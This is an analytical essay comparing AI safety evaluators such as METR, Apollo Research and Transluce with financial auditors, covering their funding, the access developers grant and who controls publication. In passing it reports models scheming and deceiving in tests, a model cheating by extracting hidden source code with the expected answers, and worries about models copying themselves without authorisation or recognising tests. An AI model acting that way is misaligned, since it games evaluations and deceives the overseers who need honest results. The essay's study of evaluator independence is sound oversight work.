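Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) re-examined the question in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* and reached a different conclusion. A company's accruals can be unusual simply because it had an unusually good or bad year. After adjusting for performance, they found no systematic evidence that companies buying more non-audit services got easier audits.

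Accruals are an indirect measure, since managers produce them and auditors only accept them. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied a decision that only the auditor makes, whether to warn that a company may not survive the coming year. Among more than a thousand US companies in financial distress, auditors who earned large non-audit fees were no less likely to give this warning. But in a similar British study by Basioudis, Papakonstantinou and Geiger (2008), distressed companies that paid high non-audit fees were less likely to receive one.

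The kind of service an auditor sells may matter more than the total fees. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) obtained a breakdown of fees for companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no significant link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit, although Congress had just banned auditors from selling either service to companies they audit. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, possibly because an auditor who prepares a company's tax return learns things that help with the audit.

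Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found that before the 2002 reforms, audits appeared weaker at clients that bought more non-audit services the following year. The pattern disappeared after the reforms. This finding points to a gap in the ban on contingent fees, because an auditor hoping for more work has a financial interest in pleasing the client even if no contract mentions it.

Large non-audit fees can also reduce investors' trust in a company's accounts, whether or not they make the audit worse. Francis and Ke (2006) found that once the fees became public, share prices reacted less to surprises in the reported profits of companies with high non-audit fees, which suggests that investors trusted those figures less.

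Taken together, the studies suggest that extra fees do not spoil the typical audit by a large firm. They are much less reassuring about auditors with weak clients, or with a lot of future business at stake. All of them are also correlational. Companies choose how much consulting to buy, and the ones that buy a lot differ in other ways from the ones that don't. (Experiments that changed who paid an auditor do exist, though they dealt with pollution rather than accounts.)

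Evaluators may not stay as independent as large accounting firms. Those firms risked lawsuits if they signed off on bad accounts, whereas no investors could sue an evaluator over a bad report. Researchers also cannot repeat the studies of accounting firms on evaluators, because they have no fee figures to analyze.

### Where evaluators get their money

METR comes closest to taking no fees from the companies it assesses. It also bans donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Previously, it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

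METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, which has invested in Anthropic. A rule about donations from developers' employees does not cover people whose employer owns part of a developer. It would be hard to write one that did without excluding a large share of the people who can afford to fund this work and want to.

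METR relies on developers for free tokens, the small units of text by which developers meter the use of their models. Some of these tokens are necessary for an assessment, because METR has to run a model to test it. They are comparable to the desk and ledgers that a client provides to an auditor, which nobody considers a gift. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. It would otherwise have to buy those tokens, so they save it money much as a grant would.

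OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it could compensate outside assessors with direct payment, API credits (prepaid use of its models through a programming interface), or both. By that description, an evaluator that declines the money but accepts the credits has still been compensated. METR discloses the free tokens it receives but treats them as separate from funding.

A theft gave outsiders some idea of the sums involved. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to one of its accounts in March and run publicly available models on it for three weeks. They used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR did not spot the theft sooner partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens that heavy traffic looked normal. And since METR wasn't paying for the tokens, it had no budget for the thieves to exceed, and it couldn't set a spending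 limit on that kind of key at the time.

The $600,000 covers only what the thieves used, not METR's own use, but it shows how much one developer's free credits can be worth within a few weeks. METR did not name the developer, so readers of its reports could not tell which company had provided the credits.

Transluce accepts gifts that METR would refuse, and publishes their share of its revenue. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, OpenAI employees provided 6% of its 2025 revenue and Anthropic employees provided 32%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. The companies themselves gave no money, and at the time of the update Transluce had never carried out a paid evaluation.

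If Anthropic's staff counted as part of Anthropic, 32% would be more than twice the level at which the rules require auditors to be concerned. The comparison is a bit unfair to Transluce, because the donors are individuals and Anthropic cannot cancel their gifts if it dislikes a report. But people who work at AI companies often own shares in them, so many of these donors probably stand to lose money if an evaluation goes badly.

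The donations could also bias an assessment against the developer. Transluce's six-week assessment in December 2026 is of OpenAI, and the larger group of Transluce's donors works for OpenAI's main rival. Accounting has no rule for this because a company's competitors do not normally fund its auditor, but Transluce's policy requires it to disclose, in each set of findings, money from the developer's immediate competitors and their employees. Similarly, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI.

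Transluce's figures count a donor as a "developer employee" only if the donor worked for a developer at the time of the gift. A person who left Anthropic last year with a large shareholding would not count, although their wealth could depend on Anthropic just as heavily. The policy also allows Transluce to sell evaluations or products to developers if it reports the share of revenue they bring in and says so when an evaluation was paid for. It sets no cap like the EU's 70%. Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

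Apollo Research asks developers for a fair market price, and its ban on contingent fees matches the one for auditors. A market price offers some protection, since an unusually generous fee can work as a bribe and an unusually low one can make the evaluator seek other favours. But the norms Apollo published in November 2025 neither limit the share of its income that may come from one developer nor commit Apollo to publishing that share. Apollo's readers therefore know less about the amounts than Transluce's readers do, even though Apollo is the one that charges.

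### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion or more in independent evaluation over five years, the largest sum anyone has attached to it. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters report, adds the two companies' shares together in its headline. The sum is also one of the hardest to interpret, because neither the individual shares nor the total shows who is paying whom.

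Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying Accenture, but the amount is unclear. Anthropic described the $1 billion as investment in building capacity, which could cover Anthropic's own staff and computing as well as Accenture's fees. Both companies also used the word "expect", which is not a commitment. If Anthropic can decide each year how much to spend, Accenture will have a reason to keep Anthropic happy, as Causholli and her colleagues saw with auditors and their clients before 2002.

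The fee would be small for a company of Accenture's size. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal instalments, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of close to $70 billion. That is far below the 15% line. The fee could matter much more to Faculty, the Accenture business that will do the work. Under the accountants' code, firms have to consider whether a client matters too much to a single office or partner, as well as to the firm.

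Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic are more worrying than the fee. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture therefore has a practice for helping other businesses use Claude, and a damning report on Claude's safety would make that work harder.

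US auditors may not have this kind of relationship with a client. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months because of its business dealings with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited. The firm's consultants had earned large sums by installing PeopleSoft's products for other companies, and the two had marketed their services together. The money came mostly from those other companies, so a breakdown of PeopleSoft's own payments to its auditor would not have revealed it. The same would be true if Anthropic published everything it pays Accenture under four tidy headings. (Accenture itself began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, and broke away in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed.)

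Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and Stanciuc notes that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Accounting has a working pool, but it pays for the regulator, the PCAOB, and not for the audits. The PCAOB gets most of its funding from a compulsory fee that it collects from listed companies according to their size, and no company can reduce its share by complaining about an inspection.

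A pool for evaluators would have to copy that feature. A single developer could then no longer punish an evaluator by withholding its fee, provided that someone else decided how to share out the money. But the few contributing developers would still pay for everything, so an evaluator might be just as reluctant to upset the industry as a whole.

### Contracts that keep the fee secret

OpenAI has been more open than most companies about its contracts with evaluators, and published excerpts from them in November 2025. One excerpt defines the confidential information that an outside tester must protect as including OpenAI's business and technology, the tester's own work, and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement".

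The fee is one of those terms, so an evaluator that signed this clause would need OpenAI's permission to tell its readers how much OpenAI had paid or on what conditions. This weakens OpenAI's assurance that payment never depends on the findings, because the evaluator could not publish the payment clause to prove it without that permission.

Publishing only a percentage might still reveal a confidential fee. If an evaluator with public annual revenue of $10 million reported that 12% came from AI developers, and it had only one developer as a client, readers could work out that the developer paid $1.2 million. Transluce has promised to publish this kind of percentage, so it would need an exemption before signing a fee confidentiality clause for paid work.

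Another of OpenAI's excerpts, apparently from a different type of agreement, is less strict and lifts confidentiality two years after the information was disclosed, except for trade secrets. Even if this applied to fees, it would keep them confidential for roughly the period in which a US company must publish its auditor's fees, the two most recent years.

OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, and some evaluators may have negotiated different terms, particularly for the embedded assessments of November 2026. The clause restricts only the evaluator, so OpenAI is free to publish its own payments, just as it published the excerpts. US law avoids this problem by requiring the audited company to disclose the fees, whatever the auditor has promised to keep secret.

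### The 15% test with free tokens included

The test for auditors divides all the fees a firm gets from one client by the firm's total fees. For METR, this could greatly overstate its dependence on the European AI Office. Their contract could account for most or all of METR's fees but only a small part of its income, because almost everything else METR receives is a donation. For evaluators, it makes more sense to divide by total income, including donations.

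Suppose an evaluator has a cash income of $10 million a year, and a developer pays it $1.2 million for evaluations. That is 12% of its income, which is within the limit. If the developer also supplies $400,000 of credits for a brief investigation of an incident, the credits count toward both the developer's support and the evaluator's total resources. The developer's share becomes $1.6 million out of $10.4 million, or 15.4%, which exceeds the limit.

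Larger gifts of credits change the result much more, as do gifts from other developers:

| What counts as income | From this developer | Total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash only | $1.2m | $10.0m | 12.0% |
| Cash and credits for one investigation | $1.6m | $10.4m | 15.4% |
| The same, plus $2m of research credits | $3.6m | $12.4m | 29.0% |
| The same, plus $5m of credits from other developers | $3.6m | $17.4m | 20.7% |

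In the last line, the evaluator looks more independent of this developer because it has accepted more resources from the developer's competitors. That is partly right, since it now has other sources of support. But it would also be drawing nearly half of its resources from the industry it assesses, and a test that considers one company at a time would miss this.

An evaluator can cross the 15% threshold without accepting any cash from the developer. If it received $10 million a year in donations, free credits worth about $1.76 million a year from a single developer would bring that developer's share of its total income, including the credits, to 15%. The thieves who broke into METR's account were using about $200,000 of credits a week, which would add up to $1.76 million in under nine weeks.

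One year of heavy work for a single client would not trigger auditors' rules, which apply only after two or three such years in a row. That seems reasonable for an incident investigation, where the work is intense and then stops. The same reasoning does not cover free research credits that a developer renews every year, which are the support an evaluator would miss most if the relationship broke down.

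The test would be hardest on evaluators that depend on fees. If all of an evaluator's income came from clients of equal size, it would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15%. There may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire the same evaluator. An organisation like Apollo could pass only by finding other customers, such as governments or companies that use AI, or by accepting grants from elsewhere. A strict five-year limit on dependence, copied from the accountants' code, could therefore push good evaluators out of the market. The milder remedy, an outside review of the work before publication, would suit the field better for now, although the reviewer would need the developer's permission to see the confidential evidence.

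### What outsiders would need to know

Outsiders can't run this test on METR, Apollo or Transluce with the figures discussed so far. The closest figure to a total is the $71 million that METR announced in August 2026, but this consists of commitments, which donors often spread over several years. If METR received the money evenly over two years and had no other income, it would have about $35 million a year, and tokens from one developer would pass 15% of the total if they were worth a little over $6 million a year. If the money were spread over four years, the threshold would be half that amount.

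Public records usually do not show who pays an evaluator. American charities file a public annual tax return that shows total revenue, but the public copy usually omits donors' names. Charities must also exclude donated services and the free use of facilities from the revenue they report on the form, and free model access would probably fall under one of these. A private company such as Apollo generally does not have to publish accounts in the United States.

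To run the test, outsiders would need the evaluator's actual income for each year and, for each developer, the cash it paid for all services. They would also need the value of the credits the evaluator used, split between those needed to test the developer's own models and those that supported other work. Donations from a developer's employees and investors should be listed separately, since readers will disagree about whether to count them. European audit firms already have to publish part of this each year, by reporting their total revenue divided between audits and other services.

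Credits are hard to value. The obvious choice is the list price, which the evaluator would otherwise have to pay and which METR seems to have used to arrive at its $600,000. The credits may cost the developer much less, but dependence is about what the evaluator would lose. Unreleased models and versions with their safeguards removed have no list price because ordinary customers cannot buy them. For those, an evaluator could report the number of tokens and let readers make their own estimate.

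Developers could easily provide most of this information. They already meter every token for billing, even when they charge nothing, and a company could publish one table a year listing each evaluator with the cash and credits it received. Developers that object to revealing individual prices could at least let evaluators state whether a single company provides more than 15% of their resources. That disclosure would also let others check whether evaluators meet Anthropic's standard of being financially independent of it.

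## Who decides what is examined

An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer can still miss a serious problem if the developer chooses what the evaluator sees. Auditors can insist on the evidence they need, and a listed company that withholds it will struggle to produce accounts its regulator accepts. Evaluators have to negotiate for access, and in December 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI publicly disputed how much Apollo was entitled to examine.

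### How an auditor controls the scope

The PCAOB's standards set a minimum amount of work for every audit of a listed US company. The auditor normally has to watch staff count the inventory, check cash and customers' debts with an outside source, and test bookkeeping entries for signs of fraud. The profession made looking at the goods and writing to customers standard in 1939, after a scandal at the drug wholesaler McKesson & Robbins. Investigators had found in 1938 that about $19 million of the company's assets did not exist, including goods supposedly held in Canadian warehouses. The auditors had relied on paperwork because normal practice did not then require either step.

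Above that minimum, the auditor decides how much evidence is enough. It needs more where the risk of error is higher, and it must make some of its tests unpredictable, for example by arriving at a warehouse unannounced. No auditor checks every transaction, and at a large company it may check only a small fraction, but the auditor chooses which transactions to check, and managers don't know the choice in advance.

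A scope limitation is anything that stops the auditor from getting evidence it needs. Some are accidental, as when a fire destroys the records. If the auditor cannot get the evidence another way, it can issue a qualified opinion, which means the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of whatever it could not check. It can also issue a disclaimer, which means it gives no opinion. When the client has imposed a significant restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim. The auditor must also tell the audit committee about serious difficulties, including uncooperative staff and unreasonably little time for the work.

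Either result has serious consequences for a listed company. SEC staff do not accept accounts with an audit opinion qualified for scope, so the company has in effect failed to file audited accounts. It can lose the right to use a short form for selling new shares and bonds, and its stock exchange can start delisting it. Many loan agreements also require an audit opinion without a scope qualification, so a lender may be able to demand repayment. Companies in Japan face similar pressures. Toshiba published quarterly results in April 2017 without its auditor's endorsement, because the auditor was not satisfied with an investigation into Toshiba's American nuclear business, and Toshiba spent much of that year trying to avoid being delisted.

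US law also protects the auditor from the company it audits. A listed company's directors and officers may not mislead the auditor about anything material. They, and anyone acting under their direction, also may not coerce or manipulate the auditor in a way that could make the accounts misleading. The SEC's examples of improper pressure include threatening to cancel the audit contract over an accounting disagreement and trying to have the partner in charge removed. Federal law has no equivalent for AI evaluators.

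### Short tests of nearly finished models

In 2025 METR published six reports on models it had tested in partnership with their developers. It had access to an early version of GPT-4.5 for about a week before its release in February, and to early versions of o3 and o4-mini for about three weeks before their release in April. METR warned in the April report that it had worked quickly, with only simple software to help the models act as agents, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. For GPT-5 in August, METR had about four weeks, and OpenAI also answered a list of factual questions about how it had trained the model. Across the industry, evaluators' time with a model before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

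An evaluator with early access may test a different version of a model from the one released. In spring 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version in which it said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's strongest finding was therefore about a version that customers never used, and readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests of the released version.

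*Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that METR, Apollo and the US government's testing centre lack the time and model access they need for rigorous tests. It recommends standard terms of access for independent evaluators.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Leaked details of training data or safeguards could help a competitor or an attacker, and every extra week of testing before release costs the developer money. An auditor's client could make similar arguments about its customer list or pricing, but it would still have to show the auditor the evidence.

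Access had improved by June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. The result was still hard to interpret because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how many cheating attempts it caught and how it scored them. METR also thought the prompts in its own test setup could affect how often a model cheats. More time and more information from the developer can help an evaluator sort out such problems, but METR had no standard to cite if it wanted to ask for either.

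When METR reviewed risk reports, it could examine documents as well as models. For its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, though METR still had to think of the right ones to ask.

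### The case for working inside the developer

On 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing final versions could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. It added that by the time of such tests, a model might already have started running unauthorised copies of itself or corrupted the training of its successor. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators inside the company with access equivalent to an employee's.

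The next day, Apollo Research published principles that centre on checking a developer's safety claims, and called them a minimal starting point. A third post, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), named the four claims that later became the basis of its assessment at OpenAI. It argued that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence to keep developing frontier models safely.

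The four claims need different kinds of evidence. To judge whether training rewarded a model for subverting its developer, an evaluator needs to see the training data and what earned a reward. To judge whether models have attempted subversion inside the company, it needs records of how staff and automated systems used them, because the training evidence cannot answer that question. An assessment based on these claims therefore has a minimum scope, much as an audit does because of the line items in a set of accounts.

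One practical objection to giving outsiders this much to examine is that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. Apollo Research accepts this but argues that spotting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that a specialist organisation could develop those skills and use them at several companies. Apollo adds that this would work only if such assessments became normal, because an arrangement with one cooperative developer would not support the specialists.

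Others have suggested what a minimum should contain. GovAI recommended in September 2026 that embedded assessments cover at least how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. METR has proposed methods for studying a developer's internal incidents, including whether training may be suppressing evidence of something worse, and for judging whether its agents could get away with serious harm. These proposals overlap a good deal and a future standard could draw on them, but for now developers can ignore them.

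### What the developers promised and what they gave

Amodei's September 2026 pledge was broad. In the passage Gyges quotes, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. On 12 September Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

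Anthropic began to carry out its pledge in October, when it gave METR's team of six access to its internal tools and systems. The team could use them almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

This is a useful way to define scope because it gives outsiders something to measure against. If Anthropic's risk team can open a file and METR cannot, somebody has to explain why. But METR will be no better informed than the risk team if other parts of the company withhold information from both. Access also doesn't guarantee good work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported.

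OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 were narrower and gave each organisation something different. METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities and decides which searches and experiments to try, subject to the access, resources and safety arrangements it has agreed with OpenAI. The terms Mowshowitz quotes let it sample checkpoints (versions of the model saved during the run), records of what the model did in training and testing, and the output of OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, but only in the run that OpenAI selected.

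Transluce has less freedom. It can examine selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments, and a handful of models, at least one of which is only for internal use. OpenAI approves the staff who come in. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can appeal a refusal to OpenAI's executives and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also approach the committee directly. The committee's role is roughly that of an audit committee in a financial audit, though it is not obliged to side with the evaluator.

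The main engagements of 2026 gave evaluators very different amounts to work with:

| Evaluator and engagement | What the evaluator could examine | Main limit on scope |
|---|---|---|
| METR, test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Remote access to one model |
| METR, review of Anthropic's February risk report | Unpublished passages, a draft internal review, written answers | One section of a report that Anthropic wrote |
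| METR at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team can use |
| METR at OpenAI, announced in November | Checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records | One training run |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Selected models and checkpoints, with related data and records | Four claims, in two stages; extent of access in dispute |
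| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks; OpenAI rules on requests for more |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, was among the researchers who told NPR that OpenAI's terms were far from employee-like. By her reading, only two of the four organisations could really talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has a list of employees it may speak to. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, Apollo must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive.

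An employee could therefore warn Apollo about a problem only with the company's knowledge. Auditors often learn about fraud from junior staff, and auditing standards require them to question people outside senior management. An auditor that could speak only to people the client had approved would face a serious scope limitation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. This is probably true, and it doesn't contradict the critics, because access to a few very sensitive tools and models can be more than any outsider had before and still be much less than an employee has.

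OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge. He took this as a sign that the company might be retreating from that stronger promise, though he hoped the pilot would lead to it. Transluce's agreement partly supports that hope, since the two sides intend to do a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

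### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly that it was not getting even the narrower access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI understood the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both men.

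Apollo knew the terms were limited when it accepted them. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Meinke complained that OpenAI then interpreted them even more narrowly.

OpenAI's announcement of 16 November, in the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, supports Apollo on the main point. For the first stage, the company promised access to selected public and unreleased models and to selected checkpoints. It also promised relevant training data and test results, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems, behaviour those systems had flagged, and researchers who could explain this material. The wording indicates more than one model, because "models" is plural and one model cannot be both public and unreleased. OpenAI explicitly described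 METR's work as covering a single run, and could have used the same wording for Apollo if it had intended the same limit.

The text is more favorable to OpenAI in other respects. It lets the company provide "selected" models and "relevant" data without specifying who selects the models or judges relevance. The promise also covers only the first of two stages, and Apollo plans a separate report on training incentives, so it would be natural to begin with training. Chen's phrase "initial access" fits a plan to start small and add more later. But Meinke was describing what OpenAI took the full scope to be, and Chen's quoted reply does not specify how much access OpenAI intended to give eventually. OpenAI could have settled much of the argument by publishing how much access it intended to give.

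Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it judged that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and that this access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". That seems right if Meinke's description is accurate. Records from part of one model's training might help Apollo assess the first claim, about incentives, for that model. Apollo could not use them to determine whether other models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, but that does not address what Apollo could examine.

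Chen's irritation is understandable, since few companies enjoy negotiating in public. An auditor in Meinke's position would normally have taken the problem privately to the audit committee, and the managers would have known that they would not get a clean opinion without providing the evidence. OpenAI's announcement does include protocols for oversight and dispute resolution, but OpenAI does not need a favourable report from Apollo to release a model or raise money. Publicity was one of the few ways Apollo could put pressure on OpenAI, apart from walking away. The two were still in talks on 5 December, and Apollo may yet get more access.

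### When readers can correct for a stated limit

A company's control over what is examined arguably matters little if the evaluator is open about it, because readers who know what the evaluator could not see can discount its conclusions accordingly. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and regards as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce's promise to publish the requests that OpenAI refuses is based on the same idea.

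The argument works when the conclusion can be limited to what was examined. METR's assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, so if METR finds no serious misbehaviour, that finding applies only to that run. It helps that OpenAI chose the run because it was the largest, which is a reason outsiders can understand and probably makes the run more important to examine. An unexplained choice would have left readers wondering whether the company had picked the run it was least worried about.

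Readers can also allow for a small sample if the evaluator drew it at random. Suppose a company has a million transcripts of its agents at work, and an evaluator reads 3,000 chosen at random and finds no attempts at subversion. If the evaluator would recognise every attempt, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one transcript in a thousand contains one. (The usual rule of thumb is to divide three by the sample size.) Up to about 1,000 of the million transcripts could still contain attempts, but readers know that limit. If the company chose the 3,000 transcripts, the calculation doesn't apply, because the company could have left out the bad ones, either deliberately or because its own monitoring had missed them.

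Even when an evaluator describes its limits perfectly and readers can correct for them, they may learn little from its report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's models have tried to subvert the developer, and an evaluator with full access would discover this 80% of the time if it were true. A clean report from that evaluator should lower the reader's estimate to about 5%. If the evaluator could search only a randomly chosen tenth of the records, and any evidence was all in one place, its chance of finding that evidence would fall to 8%. A clean report would then lower the reader's estimate only to about 19%.

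The correction fails altogether when the evaluator does not know what it is missing. An evaluator can report that OpenAI refused it a particular dataset, but not that it lacked a dataset nobody mentioned or a worried Slack conversation it had no way to read. Von Arx told NPR that employees, when interviewed, "tell you what you're missing". A short published list of refused requests can also be falsely reassuring, because the evaluator may not have known what to ask for.

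Models that recognise tests cause a similar difficulty, as Apollo Research (2026) warned in May. An evaluator that can only run tests can disclose that a model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. But neither the evaluator nor its readers can work out how far to discount a good result, because they don't know how often the model recognised the test. Apollo recommended deeper access, including to the model's inner workings, and a better-worded caveat would not replace that access.

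Auditors state their limits too, but under stricter rules. A qualification for scope has to appear in the opinion itself, in the same sentence as the favourable conclusion, so nobody can quote the full sentence without it. METR similarly puts a summary of the developer's redactions at the top of a report. Apollo's planned reports on OpenAI will list the questions it could not assess, which is the nearest thing in the field to an auditor's disclaimer. If the access stays as Meinke described it, the claim about internal use would belong on that list. A listed company in that position would have to give its auditor the missing evidence, whereas OpenAI could continue without providing it.

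## Who decides what is published

Access does the public little good if the developer can stop the evaluator from reporting what it found. The auditor of a listed company has to publish its conclusion in its own words, while AI evaluators have only the publication rights they negotiate. Those rights improved a good deal between late 2025 and late 2026, but in November 2026 Anthropic still had enough control to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

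### What an auditor must report

A listed US company must include its auditor's signed opinion with the accounts in the annual report it files with the SEC. The auditor has to discuss a draft of the opinion with the audit committee, and managers usually see it and may argue about it, but they cannot change the wording themselves. The company cannot leave out an opinion it dislikes, because its annual report would then be incomplete.

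For decades, clean opinions were almost identical from one company to the next, so investors learned little from them beyond pass or fail. Auditors now also have to describe "critical audit matters", a requirement that began in 2019 for the largest listed companies and at the end of 2020 for most others. A critical audit matter is one that belongs in the auditor's discussions with the audit committee, concerns a material part of the accounts, and required especially difficult judgement. A common example is the value of a business the company has bought. The auditor has to explain why the matter was difficult and how the audit dealt with it.

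Explaining a critical audit matter may involve facts that the company has kept private. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor is not expected to reveal them unless they are needed to explain the matter properly, and the auditor decides whether they are. A redaction right gives that decision to the company being assessed. However, critical audit matters have been less useful than their supporters hoped. Many auditors describe them in stock phrases, and PCAOB staff reported in 2020 finding no systematic evidence that investors reacted to them.

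Federal law has also required auditors to report some illegal acts since 1995. An auditor that finds signs of one must make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly trivial. The auditor must report to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company does not correct it in time, and that failure is serious enough to make the auditor change its opinion or resign. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor receives no copy, it must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if it resigns. Auditors rarely have to report to the SEC themselves, but managers know that they can.

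Auditors are much more secretive about their evidence. They publish a few pages and keep their working papers, the record of their tests and interviews, for seven years. The papers must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor unconnected to the audit to understand the work. PCAOB inspectors can read them, but investors normally cannot, and professional rules bar auditors from showing clients' confidential information to outsiders.

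Evaluators usually try to publish their evidence because, as Cotra argues, readers should not have to accept an evaluator's judgement on open scientific questions. If a developer removes the evidence and leaves the conclusion, the evaluator is in roughly the same position as a financial auditor, who normally publishes an opinion without the evidence behind it. But an evaluator's readers lose more when evidence is missing, because they have no accounting standards or inspectors to rely on.

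### OpenAI's approval clause

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. One excerpt lets the tester use its work in research and publications, as long as the use is not commercial and reveals no confidential information without written permission. The tester must also get OpenAI's written approval of the text before publishing anything. OpenAI wrote that it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit the review to those grounds. As worded, OpenAI could refuse approval because it disliked a finding.

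Under this clause, confidential information includes whatever the tester learns from a model that is not public on the proposed publication date. Each version of a model counts separately, so if an evaluator found alarming behaviour in an unreleased April version and OpenAI released a corrected version in May, the April results would still be confidential. Apollo was in a similar position with the early version of Claude Opus 4, although the developer was Anthropic and the finding did become public.

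The excerpt that ends most confidentiality after two years also lifts it immediately for noncommercial research on the public version of a model. An evaluator could therefore repeat its test on the released model and publish the result. But findings that outsiders cannot repeat, such as those based on monitoring records or a conversation with an engineer, would stay confidential for at least two years unless OpenAI approved their release. By then, a finding about a frontier model is mainly of historical interest.

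OpenAI lists examples of outside assessments that were published after it reviewed and approved them, including METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's report on the earlier model o1, and an assessment of GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. The list cannot show what OpenAI turned down or what testers left out because they expected a refusal. In June 2026, OpenAI still required METR to get approval before publishing a summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests.

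### A report the companies could not approve

METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to accept limited control over its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. It first wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its own non-public facts METR could release. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent them a draft and told them it was a notice, not a request for approval, but it made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

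The companies still controlled the evidence. Each could have any non-public information about itself removed or made anonymous, and METR told readers about this only if it considered the change highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that it had left out other interesting details without comment. The report's opening statement that nothing else important was redacted therefore reflects METR's opinion of what was important.

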